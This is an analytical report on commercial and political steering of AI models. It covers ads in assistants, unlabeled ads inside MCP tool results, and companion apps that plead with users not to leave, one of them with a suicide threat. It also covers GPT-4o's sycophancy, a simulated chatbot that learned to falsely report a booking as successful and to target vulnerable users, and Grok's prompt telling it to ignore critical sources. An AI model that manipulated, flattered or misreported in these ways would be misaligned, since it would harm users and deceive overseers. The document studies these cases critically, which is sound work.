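| Assistant | Position on ads | Evidence from | Company's main revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ads in AI search | November 2026 | Advertising |
| Google's Gemini app | No documented ads | May 2026 | Advertising |
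| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer | August 2026 | Software and cloud services |
| Perplexity | Tried ads, then dropped them | August 2026 | Subscriptions |
| Amazon's Rufus | Ads in the shopping assistant | January 2026 | Retail and cloud services |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats | May 2026 | Advertising |
| Claude | Promises no ads | May 2026 | Business customers and subscriptions |

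Google had the easiest start because it already had advertisers and an ad auction. It extended ads to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues. Ads can appear above or below a summary and, in some markets, inside it. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports a November count in which Google's AI ads were concentrated in apparel and electronics.

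The Gemini app is a useful comparison because Google could easily show ads there too. People expect ads on a search page, and Google would lose revenue if AI summaries without ads replaced its old results. The Gemini app has no such revenue to protect, and it competes with ChatGPT for users.

Microsoft also uses its existing advertising campaigns in Copilot, so putting ads there costs it little even though advertising is a small part of its business. Copilot chooses ads based on the whole conversation and introduces them with a sentence, called the "ad voice", that explains why they are relevant. This ties the ads more closely to the conversation than ChatGPT's ads, which appear in a separate box, although Copilot's ads still come after the answer.

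Amazon can profit from both the ads in Rufus and the sales that follow. In January, Schneier on Security described ads in Rufus as increasingly common.

Meta can profit from its chatbot without putting ads in it. The company may use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A user who asks about running shoes can get impartial answers and then see shoe ads in her feed. Someone who checks only the chatbot's answers for bias would miss this.

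Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024 and had abandoned them by August 2026, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. As of May, Perplexity also said that sellers could not pay to appear among its related products.

Anthropic makes the strongest promise, ruling out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, advertiser influence on its answers, and unrequested product placements. Claude models were the most persuasive in the political tests by Chen and colleagues and did about as well as the other models at selling eBooks, so lack of ability cannot explain the promise. Anthropic earns its money from customers who pay for the model, so it gives up less by refusing ads. The refusal also helps it attract users who dislike them.

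These differences suggest that revenue matters, but companies' values and executives' preferences could also explain them. The ability explanation also has some support, since most of the largest assistants with a route to advertising revenue adopted ads within about three years of ChatGPT's release.

Qiu and Mei list several academic designs for paid influence within answers, including auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the next word a model writes. They knew of no deployed system that disclosed an open auction for inserting sponsored content into answers. A company could be selling such influence secretly, but if many advertisers were buying it, someone would probably have talked.

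### Ads that only an AI agent reads

When an AI agent looks for a flight or a hotel, it often calls a tool run by another company. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The tool sends its results to the agent's model, which writes an answer for the user. If the results include a labeled ad, the user may never see the label.

In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). Only 52 of 122,656 packages for running such tools on a user's computer contained ads. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers could not examine servers that require a login and sent each of the others only a few questions.

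The servers returned 6,499 ads, which the researchers checked for five kinds of disclosure, including an explicit "sponsored" label, the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. Only 9.3% had the label, and 42.2% had none of the five. About 65% of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the tool operator's website.

The ads changed with what the agent asked. Pouryousef and colleagues compared sets of ads using an overlap score, where 1 means the sets are identical. When the agent repeated a question, the average score was 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent, for example by asking to buy a product online instead of just naming it, lowered it by 0.40. The disclosures did not become clearer when the user was about to buy.

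Adding a link that earns a commission takes little skill, so the rarity of these ads is some evidence against the ability explanation. Many operators may have too few users for ads to be worthwhile. There are now 173 advertising networks that serve AI agents and chatbots, but operators inserted at least 54% of the ads themselves, and the source of most of the others was unclear. Few of the ads carry labels, possibly because obscure operators have little reputation to lose.

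These ads could also undermine a promise like OpenAI's even if the deployer takes no money. An assistant might recommend a hotel because a tool placed it first for a commission, and the deployer could still truthfully say that its own ads had no influence. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results label each ad with its sponsor and destination, in a form the assistant's interface can display regardless of what the model writes. Nobody has yet measured how often the existing labels reach users.

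### The precedent of search advertising

In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google began selling search ads two years later.

Some search engines at the time sold places in the results themselves. In 2002, after a consumer group complained, FTC staff wrote to search companies urging them to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. The staff wrote again in 2013 because the distinction had become less noticeable, and recommended clearer labels and more visible shading or borders. The letters were guidance and imposed no fines.

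Google's labels nevertheless became less conspicuous. Around the time of the second letter, ads at the top of its results had a coloured background. Google replaced this with a small yellow "Ad" label, which it turned green in 2016. In January 2020 it introduced a black label on desktop and put website icons in the same position beside ordinary results, which made ads and ordinary results look alike. After complaints, it began testing pages without the icons. In 2022, however, it introduced a more conspicuous label, the word "Sponsored" in bold.

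Brin and Page's warning was partly right. Google made ads harder to distinguish from its ordinary results, though there is no good evidence that it sold places in those results. In 2017 the European Commission also fined Google for favouring its own shopping service. A promise about advertisers would not have prevented this. If ChatGPT follows Google's path, its ad labels and its treatment of OpenAI's own services will probably change before advertisers can buy influence over its answers.

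### Will the separation last?

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that advertising gives a chatbot's developer a second customer with more money than its users, and that the developer will gradually serve that customer instead. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts that OpenAI will move towards ads that users don't recognise, because those work best. OpenAI's plans give this view some support. In August the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and in advertising "native" usually means matching the surrounding content.

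Disappointing ad results could add to the pressure. A visit from a ChatGPT ad earns shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026). Rijo calculates that an advertiser wanting the same return as on Google should pay about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click, but one known account paid $1.72. Advertisers paying that much will eventually demand lower prices or more effective ads.

One account is not much evidence, and OpenAI has published more favourable examples. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT than through paid search, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the typical advertiser may do worse.

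The argument that trust will protect the separation between ads and answers also has a financial basis. OpenAI still earns far more from subscriptions and business customers than from ads, and those customers could switch to Claude or Gemini. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reports that OpenAI's advertising executives keep telling marketers that the user's experience comes before advertisers' returns. OpenAI would also face a stronger deception case if it secretly let ads influence answers, because it has so publicly promised not to.

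This protection depends on the size of the advertising business. Suppose that biased answers would raise ad revenue by a tenth, with a 2% yearly chance of discovery, no fine, and the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. If we treat revenue as profit, the bias would earn $100 million a year at the current rate of ad revenue. Discovery would have to cost OpenAI more than about $560 million a year, or 4% of its 2025 revenue, to make the bias unprofitable. If ads brought in $25 billion a year, the bias would earn $2.5 billion, and discovery would have to cost more than about $14 billion a year. OpenAI would have more to lose, but much of it would be ad revenue, and advertisers may not leave a chatbot because it favours them.

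## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Few people open them for product advice, so the companies that run them have little to gain from slanting recommendations. These companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and they tend to earn more when users stay longer and come back more often. When a user says goodbye, the company has a chance to persuade her to stay.

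De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when users say goodbye to a chatbot. They first checked whether people do this at all by searching real conversations for 60 common expressions such as "ttyl". A goodbye appeared in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

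### What six apps replied to a goodbye

The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o simulating the user. After four exchanges they sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

The most common kind of manipulative reply (34%) suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the companion sounded hurt or dependent (21%), demanded an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few (3%) ignored the goodbye. The shares total more than 100%, apparently because some replies fitted two categories.

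| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

On average, 37.4% of replies from the five apps other than Flourish counted as manipulative, or about 31% with Flourish included. Some of these replies are mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone. Even if we exclude that whole category, nearly a quarter of the replies from the five apps still count.

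### Does the business model explain the differences?

Differences in ability are an unlikely explanation. All six apps run on language models, and one line of instructions is enough to make such a model plead with a user to stay.

Flourish had the least to gain from pleading with users to stay, since it sold no extras and showed no ads. It is also a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues expected it to send no manipulative replies, and it sent none in 200 conversations, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. This fits the incentive explanation, but the instructions for a wellness assistant would probably produce calm goodbyes even at a company that badly wanted engagement. One app is not enough to separate the effect of the business model from that of the design goal.

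The other five apps are harder to explain. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI all offer large collections of characters, but PolyBuzz and Talkie showed ads and had about twice Character.AI's rate. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, because Chai also showed ads and had the lowest rate of the five.

The audit's method may account for some of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye whether or not the company wants it to. They started conversations with Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through programming interfaces, which, as with ChatGPT, may not behave like the consumer apps.

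### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones modelled on those in the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

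| Companion's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

In Harvard's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), every manipulative reply to a goodbye kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The number of messages sent after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times, a figure that is so large mainly because people who got the neutral reply sent hardly any. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye, a company that always answered it with "one more thing" would lengthen the average conversation by about ten seconds, or roughly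 1% of a 15-minute chat. The gain would be larger in long conversations, where goodbyes are more common.

The "one more thing" reply made people curious, while the pushier replies made some people angry. Those who got angry sent more messages but did not stay longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

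De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these participants answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One comforted the pleading chatbot by telling it that it had been "more than enough". In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

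### Would the costs deter a company?

Some of these replies seem bad for business. When the companion grabbed the user's arm, the average intention to quit rose by 28 points, and agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 37. People were also much more willing to warn others about the app. When the companion said it needed the user, the damage was almost as great, and people stayed only 26 seconds longer than after a neutral goodbye.

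The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and did not significantly worsen any of these measures. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but did not hold this against the company. In the profit condition, g is small for this reply, but the expected loss may be close to zero, so a company that depends on engagement would have little reason to avoid it.

The experiment may have understated how much manipulative replies make users want to quit, though. It compared them with a curt neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", after which the intention to quit was already 46. The manipulative replies might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues also did not measure whether people came back the next day, which matters more to a subscription company than an extra 82 seconds, particularly since every additional message uses computing power.

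The reply may also become less effective as users learn to recognise it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

### Did the companies intend it?

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues leaves open whether the replies discouraging users from leaving came from developers' instructions, from training the models to hold users' attention, or from an unplanned side effect of training. A model trained on novels and film scripts, which contain many scenes of lovers begging each other to stay, may produce similar replies without any instruction to do so.

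Most companies probably did not choose the manipulative replies in the audit one by one. If they had tuned their goodbyes for profit, the most common kind should have been hints at something the user would miss, which kept people longest and offended them least. These hints made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. In about a third, the companion sounded hurt or held the user back, and these two kinds were the most likely to drive people away. Companies may still have trained their models on a crude measure such as conversation length, which could reward clinginess in general.

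Interviews also suggest that some of this behaviour comes from role-play. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom shared excerpts from their chats. When one woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book, so the company had not written the threat, but its system did not block it. A man whose companion ran on ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a romantic partner, told it he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

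Another participant described something closer to a sales technique. Her companion on the app BIMOBIMO would get angry and block her, and she used up her daily free messages winning him back, so she had to pay for more. The company set the message limit, but we can't tell from her account whether it planned the arguments.

The design of the apps is better evidence of intent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps in November 2025. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription offers and had it respond happily when the user bought it something. Replika, Linky and Paradot all gave daily rewards for opening the app and tracked the "relationship" through levels the user could raise. A language model might learn to plead from its training data, but someone at the company has to design a subscription screen.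 These companies evidently meant to turn attachment into revenue, which makes it more plausible that they would leave clingy goodbyes in place once they knew about them.

De Freitas and colleagues published their audit of six companion apps in August 2025, so the companies could have known the results since then. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit, so it is unclear whether the apps still discourage users from leaving as often. Rauh and colleagues told each of their five companions that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them to stay, and Linky's and Replika's asked why they were going. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel mildly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture. Replika is the only app in both studies, but one reply cannot show whether its 31% rate has changed, and many ordinary businesses also ask departing customers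 why they are leaving.

### Replika's fine and Character.AI's bankruptcy

In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Replika's maker, Luka, marketed the app deceptively and encouraged emotional dependence. Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, but for data protection failures. According to the authority's announcement, *AI*, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages when the authority blocked the app in February 2023. The authority also found Luka's newer age checks deficient. Luka appealed. The fine gives Luka a reason to fix its data practices, but not to change how Replika responds when users try to leave.

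Character.AI faced much more serious claims. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and other families brought similar cases over suicides and self-harm. In November 2025 the company stopped allowing users under 18 to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. The ban on open-ended chats fits the incentive explanation, because Character.AI restricted the group whose use had led to the most legal trouble and let adults continue as before.

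On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs alongside possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its enormous legal costs had contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the bankruptcy to the lawsuits, let alone to the manipulative goodbyes.

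The filing also describes a large and engaged user base, but that engagement evidently did not bring in enough money to cover computing and other costs. Other companion companies may also overestimate what an extra minute of conversation is worth to them, as Facebook seems to have done with angry reactions.

Financial trouble can make steering more attractive, because a company that may not survive the year has a low δ. It also cannot pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so if it is worth $50 million, a $500 million fine deters it little more than a $50 million one. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but when it filed for bankruptcy, it said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer.

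### What the companion laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

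California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Companies must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Neither law, as passed, prohibits a companion from pleading with a user to stay. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their companions from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. A severe enough case might still violate general laws on unfair or manipulative practices. Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that most of the hundreds of chatbot bills in other states also focus on disclosure.

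Telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to help when they try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues told participants that they would be talking to an AI companion, and the manipulative replies worked anyway, after as little as five minutes. A reminder after three hours comes far too late to prevent this.

Legislators could instead require companions to accept a user's goodbye, as Chen and Hiniker recommend to designers. Regulators would not have to prove that a company intended its companions to plead, and they could check compliance with little effort. The audit used 200 short conversations per app and no internal documents.

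## The GPT-4o flattery episode: steering that came from training

The audit of companion apps could not show whether anyone had ordered the pleading replies, but OpenAI has published two accounts of a comparable case. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Neither account describes anyone asking for flattery.

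### From the training run to the rollback

OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

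OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

The update did well in automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

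The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI gave HH's good metrics more weight than its testers' unease and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April.

Users began to complain right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started returning to an earlier version of the model.

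### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes it harder to describe the flattery as a surprise.

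The general risk was already known. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company tracks this figure because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. A higher share also helps the business, even though ChatGPT had no ads at the time, because daily users are more likely to subscribe and a growing audience helps justify the company's valuation to investors. This incentive could matter even if OpenAI did not want a flattering model, as long as it preferred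 the version that brought more people back.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mechanism mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

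Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained chatbot agrees with it in 20% of its answers. When people compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. If the answers differ in no other way that people care about, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^β

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores and away from its original behaviour. The original odds of agreeing with the false belief are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The chatbot agrees 23% of the time at β = 1, about 41% at β = 5, and about 65% at β = 10. People have the same slight preference in all three cases.

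The same optimisation makes the chatbot agree less often if people slightly prefer to see the error corrected. If 45% choose the agreeing answer, the chatbot at β = 10 agrees only about 3% of the time. Optimisation therefore amplifies a preference already present in the ratings rather than creating one.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above disagreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and return the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy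 rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

A developer can cancel the effect by subtracting points for agreement with false beliefs. In the example, subtracting exactly as many points as the ratings added for agreement would keep the rate at 20%. But agreement is hard to recognise reliably, because a chatbot can endorse a belief by leaving out the facts against it.

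This also helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test did not reveal the problem. If users like flattery, a test based on which version they like will favour the flattering one. The test measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it had the same flaw. The testers were useful because they judged the answers by a different standard.

### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

A study published months before the April update had found far worse behaviour in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

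In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

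Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying in the booking setting, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

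The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so these results show what such training can produce but not how often it does so. The April update showed that ratings from real people can contribute to flattery. In its accounts, OpenAI does not make the much stronger claim that the model singled out vulnerable users.

Later work also suggests that developers can use ratings more cautiously. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* used "love" reactions as a reward because they correlated with users staying long term. It warns that this reward alone would mainly favour a positive tone, and combines it with separate checks for helpfulness and factual accuracy.

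### What flattering advice does to people

Flattery is harder to notice when a chatbot tells someone she was right to stop speaking to her sister than when it praises a business idea. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of personal advice and found that 11 models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

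In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more "in the right" afterwards than those whose chatbot criticised them, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

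Participants in the live experiment also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

The comparison probably exaggerates these effects. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot treated the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have been avoiding condemnation as much as seeking flattery, and a tactful chatbot that explained the other person's view might have done as well as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that readers often took neutral replies as approval. It is also impossible to know who was right in the live conflicts.

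The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates say little about current ones.

### Why users may not punish flattery

The economic models discussed earlier assume that users who discover bad advice leave, or at least trust the chatbot less. Flattery can make L, the loss after discovery in the profit condition, negative because users come back more often even though the advice is worse. A rival with a more candid chatbot then gets lower ratings and has little reason to advertise its candour.

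General scepticism about AI does not help much either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its advice changed their judgement about as much as advice they thought came from a person.

People's liking for flattery may not last. After a single session, the participants reported what they intended to do, but someone who loses a friend after taking bad advice might change her mind about the adviser. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. But many people will never connect the lost friendship with the chatbot. HH also did well on daily returns, which capture more than a momentary reaction, though an A/B test may be too short to show people tiring of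 praise.

Later events at OpenAI suggest that some users' liking for flattery can last. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users said GPT-5 felt colder and that losing GPT-4o was like losing a friend. The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for subscribers.

In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Competition gave the company a reason to make the chatbot more agreeable.

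### Training for the next message

HH's tendency to prolong conversations resembles the companion apps' pleas at goodbye but is milder, and the developer of this general assistant says it was unintended. Meta, by contrast, has made continued conversation an explicit goal for some of its chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

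Meta based the chatbot's main reward on trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. The company also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used these predictions to help choose which replies the chatbot should learn from. In week-long tests on the public, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, and the largest gain in depth of engagement was 19.4%.

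These characters exist for entertainment, so a reply may get an answer simply because it is funnier. A guilt trip may also get an answer, and predicting whether the user will write back does not distinguish it from a good joke. Nie and colleagues found such behavioural signals noisy even after extensive filtering, which is one reason they relied mainly on annotators.

### The metric and the optimiser

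The spread of sycophancy across companies supports the ability explanation. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight. Their developers earn nothing when someone chats with a downloaded copy for an extra hour, yet these models also endorsed users' actions. If sycophancy depended on profiting from engagement, one would expect much less of it in these models.

These developers still want people to like their models, however, and they use similar training methods. A desire for good ratings is a weaker and more general incentive than a commission on flights, but it is enough to make human approval part of the training score. Under the formula of Shapira and colleagues, training harder on the same ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Greater technical ability can therefore increase sycophancy without any change in what the company wants.

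OpenAI's incentives influenced its choice of a measure of success, and the power of the training process determined how far the model would go to satisfy that measure. Incentives therefore explain only part of the episode. A manager who pays commissions knows roughly what a salesman will do to earn them, but OpenAI rewarded its model for winning approval and found out afterwards what the model had learned to do to get it.

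### Did reputation work?

The rollback is good evidence that public anger can restrain a company. OpenAI withdrew a version with better usage figures after one weekend of complaints. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

But the company acted only after the public had seen the flattery, although its own testers had been uneasy before the release. HH's flattery was also unusually easy to notice, because the model praised absurd ideas and people could post its replies. A model that only took each user's side in family arguments would have produced far fewer embarrassing examples.

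The version that OpenAI went back to, the March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. So until August, ChatGPT's default model was one that the company knew to be sycophantic. Since the reported reason was technical quality and not usage, it would be unfair to call this deliberate steering for profit. Still, OpenAI evidently preferred a mildly flattering model to a weaker one.

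Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. By February 2026, a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and at least one killing, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

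OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only subscribers could use GPT-4o and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) reported that many found the newer GPT-5.2 cold by comparison.

To Vima gives another reason for the removal. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. The article also reports that staff had credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. By early 2026 few people still used it, newer models could keep most of the audience, and the lawsuits were multiplying, so OpenAI had much less to gain from keeping the model and more to lose.

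## Grok and state-supervised chatbots: steering for political ends

Someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote political instructions into the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, and outsiders could read several of them. By contrast, OpenAI's accounts of its flattering model don't describe anyone asking for flattery. Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on X, the social network whose engineers had boosted Musk's posts in February 2023.

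### Four episodes in 2025

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI had released its Grok 3 model the week before, and Musk was promoting Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out.

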